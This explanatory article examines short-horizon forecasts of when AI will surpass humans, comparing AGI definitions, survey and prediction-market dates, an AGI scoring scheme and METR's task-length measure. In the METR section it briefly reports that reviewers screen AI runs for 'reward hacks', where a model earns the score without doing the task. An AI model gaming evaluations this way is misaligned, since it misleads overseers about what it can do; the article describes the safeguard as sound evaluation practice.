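# Quantitative metrics in short-horizon forecasts of when AI will surpass human abilities

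## What a short-horizon forecast claims and what makes it checkable

A short-horizon forecast is a claim that AI will surpass human abilities across many domains within about five years of the date of the claim. Most such claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but they roughly agree that it means AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Around 2020, the usual estimates put AGI near the middle of the century. Estimates have since moved much closer to the present, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation.

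The shortest dates tend to come from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI", his term for systems beyond Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI to reach Nobel level in several fields within one to two years. Forecasting groups also publish dates, usually based on a model. The AI Futures Project, whose members include the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised its dates several times since.

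Survey panels and prediction platforms give later dates. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. On Metaculus, a website that pools and scores its users' predictions, the date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Neither date falls within five years, and Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus uses a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, which makes its date earlier. They also caution against counting companies' forecasts and spending as separate evidence, since the firms that invest the most are often the ones that announce the earliest dates.

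### The parts of a checkable forecast

Checking a forecast requires terms that believers and sceptics can both accept before the date arrives, which forecasters call resolution criteria. A checkable forecast specifies an event, a measure with a threshold, a date, a probability, the conditions under which the forecast holds, and interim markers that should appear earlier if the forecaster is right.

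The event in a forecast needs a precise definition. An AI system may have a capability inside the company that built it long before customers use it widely, and wide use may come long before economists can see any effect on productivity or jobs. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. The wording of the event matters just as much. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

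Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a vague claim is more likely to turn out true, while a detailed one is more useful to think with even if it is individually unlikely. In the discussion of the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, a reader objected that people would argue for years over whether AI had crossed Ord's preferred threshold, the point at which it causes dramatic changes to civilization. Ord replied that precise definitions focus attention on the wrong thing. If the event is that AI can replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs, the forecast depends on the last and oddest of those jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility. His argument is reasonable for planning but doesn't help much with scoring, because someone still has to decide whether the event occurred. A forecaster can forecast a precisely defined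 event and argue separately for its link to the important one.

Forecasters often use a benchmark as their measure, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows comparison between AI systems. Benchmarks become saturated over time, meaning that the best systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. A forecast that uses a saturated benchmark as its threshold is no longer informative. For example, MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s.

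A forecast without a measure is hard to grade, as State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) shows. This forecast page of an annual review of the field also lists the review's earlier predictions and their grades. One prediction from 2018 was that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives. The graders called it partly right and added that it was not clear how to evaluate it. A 2025 prediction with specific figures was easier to grade. It was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, alongside $5 billion of advertising spending on such agents. The graders could establish neither figure, so they recorded a miss.

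The conditions attached to a forecast are easy to forget. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, for example by governments. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its authors assumed the opposite. The group now states that its forecasts are conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". This makes the claim clearer but harder to refute, because after any pause the group can fairly say that the condition was not met.

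Interim markers let a reader judge a forecast before its target date. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had included predictions for the period before powerful AI. He wrote his own operational definition and put the chance at about 6%. Sarma and colleagues suggest two possible markers: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI that does more than half of AI research. They argue that either one should lead people who expect a late arrival to reconsider.

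### Two forecasts side by side

The State of AI Report 2026, published on October 8, 2026, contains nine predictions for the following year. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The AI Futures Project's forecasts include the arrival of an Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The dates in the table are medians, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then.

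| Part | State of AI Report | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AGI, without a definition | Automated Coder |
| Measure and threshold | None | Estimates from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives to programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company |
| Date | 2027 | Medians of April 2026: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Probability | None | 50% at each median; Brendan Halstead, a third author, gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 |
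| Conditions | None | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Interim markers | None | The dated path of *AI 2027*, against which the group grades actual progress |

Even the date in the left-hand column is less firm than it looks. The State of AI Report will grade its predictions in 2027, with almost three months of the year left if the next edition also comes out in October.

The right-hand column also has a weakness. An Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but a company has no reason to test this or publish the result. Forecasters therefore have to use the measures as proxies, and these match the event only loosely. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Still, a critic can see where the uncertainty is and argue about it, which isn't possible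 with a two-word forecast.

### How to read the numbers

Forecasters usually get from a measure to a date by extrapolation: they fit a line or curve to past results and extend it into the future. Many quantities in AI have grown by a roughly constant factor per month, so forecasters describe them by their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. The arithmetic is simple. If the doubling time is *d*, the time until a quantity reaches a target is

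*d* × log₂(target ÷ present value).

Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and a forecaster wants to know when they will manage tasks that take a forty-hour working week. That is about 5.3 doublings away, which would take a little over three years with a doubling time of seven months and under two years with four. Task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR, a research organization that measures it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the current doubling time was four months. This three-month difference in doubling time moves the forecast date by about 16 months. Extrapolation cannot show whether the trend will continue, because it assumes that no breakthrough or plateau will change it.

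Because of such uncertainties, a careful forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the median is only one point in that range. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for an Automated Coder means he thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after then, not that he expects it in 2028. If mid-2028 passes without one, that is an outcome to which he gave a 50% probability.

A forecast can have a median of 2028 and still give the event only a small chance of happening in 2028. The discussion of Ord's essay includes a similar example from one of Kokotajlo's distributions for transformative AI, broadly AI with dramatic effects on the whole world. The distribution implies a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The median falls in the next term, which starts in January 2029, because the cumulative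 probability passes 50% there. But the chance of arrival during that term is only 35%, and if that were spread evenly over the four years, each year would get less than 9%.

An interval shows a forecast's uncertainty better than a median does. An 80% interval usually leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to after 2050, even though he is known for short timelines. The late side stretches further than the early side because, as the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, growth in computing power and the number of human researchers is projected to slow over time. If progress is slower than expected, the remaining uncertainty therefore spreads over many more years.

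Newspapers have missed these distinctions. The title of *AI 2027* refers to the year that was roughly Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication his median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though 2027 was still the mode, the single most likely year. When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. Part of that delay came from comparing two different statistics. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected the comparison and repeated that the group could not confidently predict a specific year. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but by April 2026 it had moved about a year and a half earlier.

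### A field without a track record

One forecast with a probability attached proves little, whatever the outcome. Forecasters earn trust through calibration: over many resolved questions, the events to which they gave 70% should happen about 70% of the time. For AGI no such record exists. Sarma and colleagues, whose review came out in April 2026, concluded that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate and independent validation of its most influential models. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and the researchers checked it. It collects existing work and adds no new data.)

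The lack of a track record is partly unavoidable, since AGI is a one-time event that has not happened. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish expert predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Metaculus has a good record on the questions it has resolved, but success on narrow, short-term questions may not carry over to a broad and unprecedented one. No one knows whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to people with a proven record of forecasting other things.

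The lack of independent validation is easier to remedy. Single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and Sarma and colleagues found that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The AI Futures Project's revisions suggest how much such checks could matter. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the group's model. The model that replaced it, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, a shift about as long as the entire horizon of these forecasts.

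By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive, and all three gave similar dates. The group found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

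Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals, but not specific predicted years. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not whether it predicts the right year. They recommend that funders support forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which resolve soon enough to give forecasters a record before AGI arrives.

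## Defining the point at which AI surpasses humans

The most widely quoted dates for AI surpassing humans come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its surveys cover two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to judge both events by feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

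Neither event would be easy to observe. Because only feasibility counts, HLMI could arrive before anyone had built the machines, leaving observers nothing to test. "Every task" also includes physical work, so a single task that people still did more cheaply would delay HLMI. The definition has barely changed since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, so it is good for tracking how opinion changes, but it would be a poor basis for a bet.

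HLMI also has other meanings. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although their own summary correctly gives "every task". Matching a typical human in most professions is a much lower bar than doing every task, so anyone who takes 2047 as the date for the lower bar will think the surveyed researchers were more cautious than they were. Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment, which the survey's instructions rule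 out.

### Definitions with a test attached

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the April and May 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute's regular survey. Participants include AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at forecasting. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, with human performance in 2025 as the baseline. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

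An observer could buy such a system, give it work and compare its cost with that of human workers. Because of the cost condition, a system that did everything at three times the human wage could count as AGI for the panel but not as HLMI for AI Impacts. Nobody is going to test every occupation, so the institute defined the forecast event as more than half of the panelists agreeing that AGI exists.

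This gives a definite answer, but it makes the forecast a prediction of a future vote. The date then includes the time the panel takes to be convinced, and panelists may apply the criteria loosely. The forecast is also easy to misreport. Readers objected that *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that launched the panel, presented a question about what panelists would conclude as if it were a plain probability. The institute corrected the post and the report behind it.

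A footnote in the institute's own 2026 post gives a different version of the panel's definition, in which AGI arrives when a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version replaces the 90th percentile with the best performer and drops the cost limit. The version with exact thresholds is safer to quote because the institute presents it alongside its results.

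Metaculus uses fixed tests instead of a vote. For its "weakly general" AI, one system has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college admission exam and learn an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" has to pass harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, high scores on knowledge and programming benchmarks, and the assembly of a model car by a robot. Since a system must pass every test, the date depends on the one it passes last. A system could pass them all and still be unable to do an office job. A platform needs criteria this narrow to settle its questions, and Sarma and colleagues think they probably explain Metaculus's relatively early dates.

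The first of the AI Futures Project's milestones is the Automated Coder, which the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) narrowed slightly by tying it to the leading AI company rather than to any company building AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the project's definition of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only TED-AI amounts to surpassing humans across many domains. An Automated Coder would replace one profession at one company, so Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for that milestone isn't a forecast of AGI by mid-2028, although people reading headlines could easily mistake it for one.

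### Scoring generality from ten domains

A system either meets each of these definitions or doesn't. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a score for how far a system has progressed toward AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. The score's structure comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities and underlies many intelligence tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which builds on the same framework, notes that the score omits six physical or sensory domains. Each of the remaining ten domains contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total.

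Each domain has weighted parts. General knowledge, for example, has five equal parts: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. GPT-4 got full marks on the first four and none for culture, scoring 8 out of 10. GPT-5 got half marks for culture and scored 9.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
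| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points, with no gain in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% around the start of 2029, but that date would mean very little because one of the ten domains stayed at zero.

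Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but adding the domain scores together also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system that could never store a new memory could still score 90%. Someone who thinks memory is essential for most jobs would say such a system is much further from AGI than 90% suggests.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much the averaging method matters. It compares the ordinary average with the geometric average, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. With the geometric average, GPT-4's general knowledge score falls from 80 to 6.3 because it scored zero on culture, while GPT-5's falls only from 90 to 87.1.

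A geometric average that includes a zero is always zero, so the calculation has to replace the zero with a small number. Using 0.0001 gives the 6.3, while using 1 would give about 40. Applying the same method to GPT-5's ten domains, with 0.0001 for memory storage, lowers its score from 57% to about 15%. The geometric average makes a missing ability visible, but the exact figure depends heavily on the number chosen to replace zero.

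The 57% score also describes a model from August 2025, several generations behind the best systems of late 2026, so it doesn't measure how close AI is to AGI now. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and work that came out in June 2026 still relied on their 2025 results. Anyone who wants to use the score in a forecast would first need to run the tests on a current model.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) compares several families of AGI definitions. It rates the psychometric approach highly for using well-established tests and specifying precisely which humans AI is compared with. It also finds that the psychometric definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could in principle score 100% and still need a person to set it every task. Because the standard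 is a well-educated adult, even a perfect score would not show that the system was better than a good lawyer or chemist at their own work.

### How far the wording moves the date

The dates below are those by which each group of forecasters gave the event a 50% chance of happening. The Metaculus dates come from its list of AGI questions as of July 26, 2026.

| Event | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|
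| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| The panel's AGI | Superforecasters and experts, spring 2026 | 2047 and 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

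Some of these forecasts will already have changed. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is a separate event, so 2027 does not replace the table's date for the Automated Coder.

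The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which put the two questions to the same population at the same time. In 2023, the question about tasks gave a date of 2047, while the question about occupations gave 2116, 69 years later. This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation is left. Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap, since respondents are assigned a question at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

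Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may predict actual adoption despite instructions not to. The lead-up to the questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common group of answers was computer and mathematical jobs, which are similar to the respondents' own work.

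The gap is smaller for early dates. In 2023, the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years apart. For a short-horizon forecast, this part of the distribution is more relevant than the 2040s, when the group is often quoted as expecting human-level AI.

The forecast date also depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents estimated the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years (about 2040), and the second group's after 34 years (about 2057). Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get the headline year of 2047.

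Analysts make further choices after collecting the answers. Each respondent gives only three combinations of year and probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%, which isn't the same as the middle respondent's answer. These choices don't always matter much. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date for HLMI by one year, from 2059 to 2060.

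AI Impacts published its newest survey results in September 2026 but ran the survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, still 56 years apart. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 for the analysis. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it drew names from. The answers also predate almost two years of fast progress, so 2042 is best read as what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

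The panel's dates are more recent, but they come with a condition that people often omit when quoting them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median year of 2050, along with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, applies only if that happens. The overall chance of AGI is therefore about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the second half of the 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median probability and the median year need not come from the same experts, but it shows that quoting 2050 alone makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

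Definitions may not explain every difference between the dates in the table. HLMI is in most respects harder to reach than the panel's AGI, since it includes physical tasks, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its date is earlier. The panel's requirements of a product on sale and a majority vote could explain some of this gap, but hardly eight years or more. It seems more likely that the groups had different expectations or were asked in different ways.

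### When two dates can both be right

Most of these definitions concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it or how it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues treat these as three stages: a capability exists, it becomes part of widely used products and workflows, and it begins to have measurable effects on society. In their example, a computer scientist who gives a date of 2030 is forecasting the first stage, and an economist who gives 2045 is forecasting the third.

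HLMI, full automation of labour, TED-AI and a high AGI score all belong to the first stage. The panel's definition of AGI goes slightly further by requiring a product on sale. An Automated Coder would exist once a single company depends on AI for its programming, possibly long before anyone else does. None of the dates in the table is a forecast of when the economy will change. Respondents estimated when full automation of labour would be possible, although the term suggests economic change and Sarma and colleagues read it that way.

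The time to allow between the stages is hard to estimate. US factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which would make past gaps a poor guide.

Some forecasters estimate separately when AI will be able to do most jobs and when it will actually do them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates a "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than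 ten. His reasons for a long gap include regulation and the time needed to train AI for particular uses, and he notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044, though the sum of two medians only approximates the median of the total. A newspaper could accurately report either that Alexander expects AI to be able to do nearly all office work by 2034 or that he expects people to keep half of it into the 2040s.

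Which stage matters depends on the decision. A government worried about dangerous capabilities has to watch the first stage, since a model can do harm before it is widely available. Officials who set labour and education policy can wait for more evidence from the later stages.

### Disagreement under a single definition

Fixing the definition removes some disagreement but leaves a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked all its experts identically worded questions, so differences in wording cannot explain their disagreement. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For instance, one question asked for the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems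 that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, even though they had read the same definition. Individual answers varied widely, yet only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

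People can disagree about whether AI has already surpassed humans. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to show what the field believes. Some of the disagreement comes from the definition, which includes no test and leaves respondents to decide how wide "a wide range" is.

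Sarma and colleagues trace other differences to disagreements about AI itself: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how much progress will speed up once AI does the research. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model and use the same definition of an Automated Coder, but their medians were still two years apart in April 2026.

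## Measuring progress by the length of task AI can complete

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their dates for an Automated Coder partly on METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

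*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure because benchmarks saturate quickly and their scores are hard to compare. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard ones on the same scale, so a single chart can show both GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025), with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

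The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, although the name misleads people into thinking it is how long an AI can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its results, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the systems complete. A batch of short tasks doesn't count as one long task, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times.

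### How METR computes a horizon

The work starts with a set of tasks, originally 170. Sixty-six take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. A nine-minute example is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A program scores every task.

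METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For 21 tasks that no human attempted, the researchers estimated the length.

Next, the AI attempts each task several times, with software that lets it run commands and use other tools. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR later used six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is human performance, which for RE-Bench is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for "reward hacks", runs in which the AI gets the score without doing the task as intended. METR says the whole process usually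 takes at least one to two weeks per model.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *b* that best match the runs, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80% on the same curve.

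Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386. The ratio of 289 to 27 is about 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so *b* is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, about 0.41. This means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. For a one-hour task, log₂(289 ÷ 60) is about 2.27, and the formula gives a 71% chance of success, compared with about 43% for an eight-hour task.

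The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because this decline is gradual. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so among tasks that take people an hour, an AI may find some easy and others impossible. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks the AI can and can't do, and to a lesser extent inconsistent results on the same task. The AI reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that few are impossible for it.

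For the models that Kwa and colleagues measured, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times shorter. Some readers of METR's data noticed that the success rates of Claude models did not fall steadily as tasks lengthened from two to 16 hours, which may help explain the larger gap. The fitted curve can only fall, so results like these tend to flatten it, and a flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart.

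### The series since GPT-4

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates in January 2026. It enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14, and removed or corrected tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The table gives selected results from this suite, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
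| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from the January release. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), and those for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report of METR's evaluation.

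On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures predate the correction, so those for the newer models are probably somewhat too high. The error is small compared with the intervals, since 20% is about a third of a doubling.

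Much of the uncertainty is shared between models. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any particular model's horizon.

They also read failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. Only two of 32 failures by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had this cause. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, although o1 was failing on harder tasks. Newer models were better at recovering from mistakes, which matters more on longer tasks because there are more chances to make one.

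### How fast the horizon doubles

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The January 2026 release gives three doubling times for each version of the suite, depending on which models the fit includes.

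| Models released since | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Growth per year on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The slowest and fastest growth rates differ greatly, and people often quote one figure without the period it covers. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's main figure was about seven months. Four months is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023.

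The shorter doubling times suggest that progress accelerated, but the shortest one is based on the fewest models. METR gives no uncertainty interval for the 2024 fit. The 2025 paper had only seven leading models for a similar period, and its researchers said they had low confidence in that trend. A weakness of the 2019 fit in version 1.1 is that it uses old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not run on the new suite.

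The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR changed its suite of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, although the AI models had not changed. The estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time since 2023 falls within the original suite's interval, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so this is limited evidence that the estimate is robust to the choice of tasks.

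Estimates of how long tasks take people can also distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and got a doubling time of only about 70 days. The benchmark's task lengths were estimates of how long an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code would need. METR's contractors took longer than estimated, especially on the easiest tasks. The estimates therefore understated the horizons of weaker models and overstated the rate of growth.

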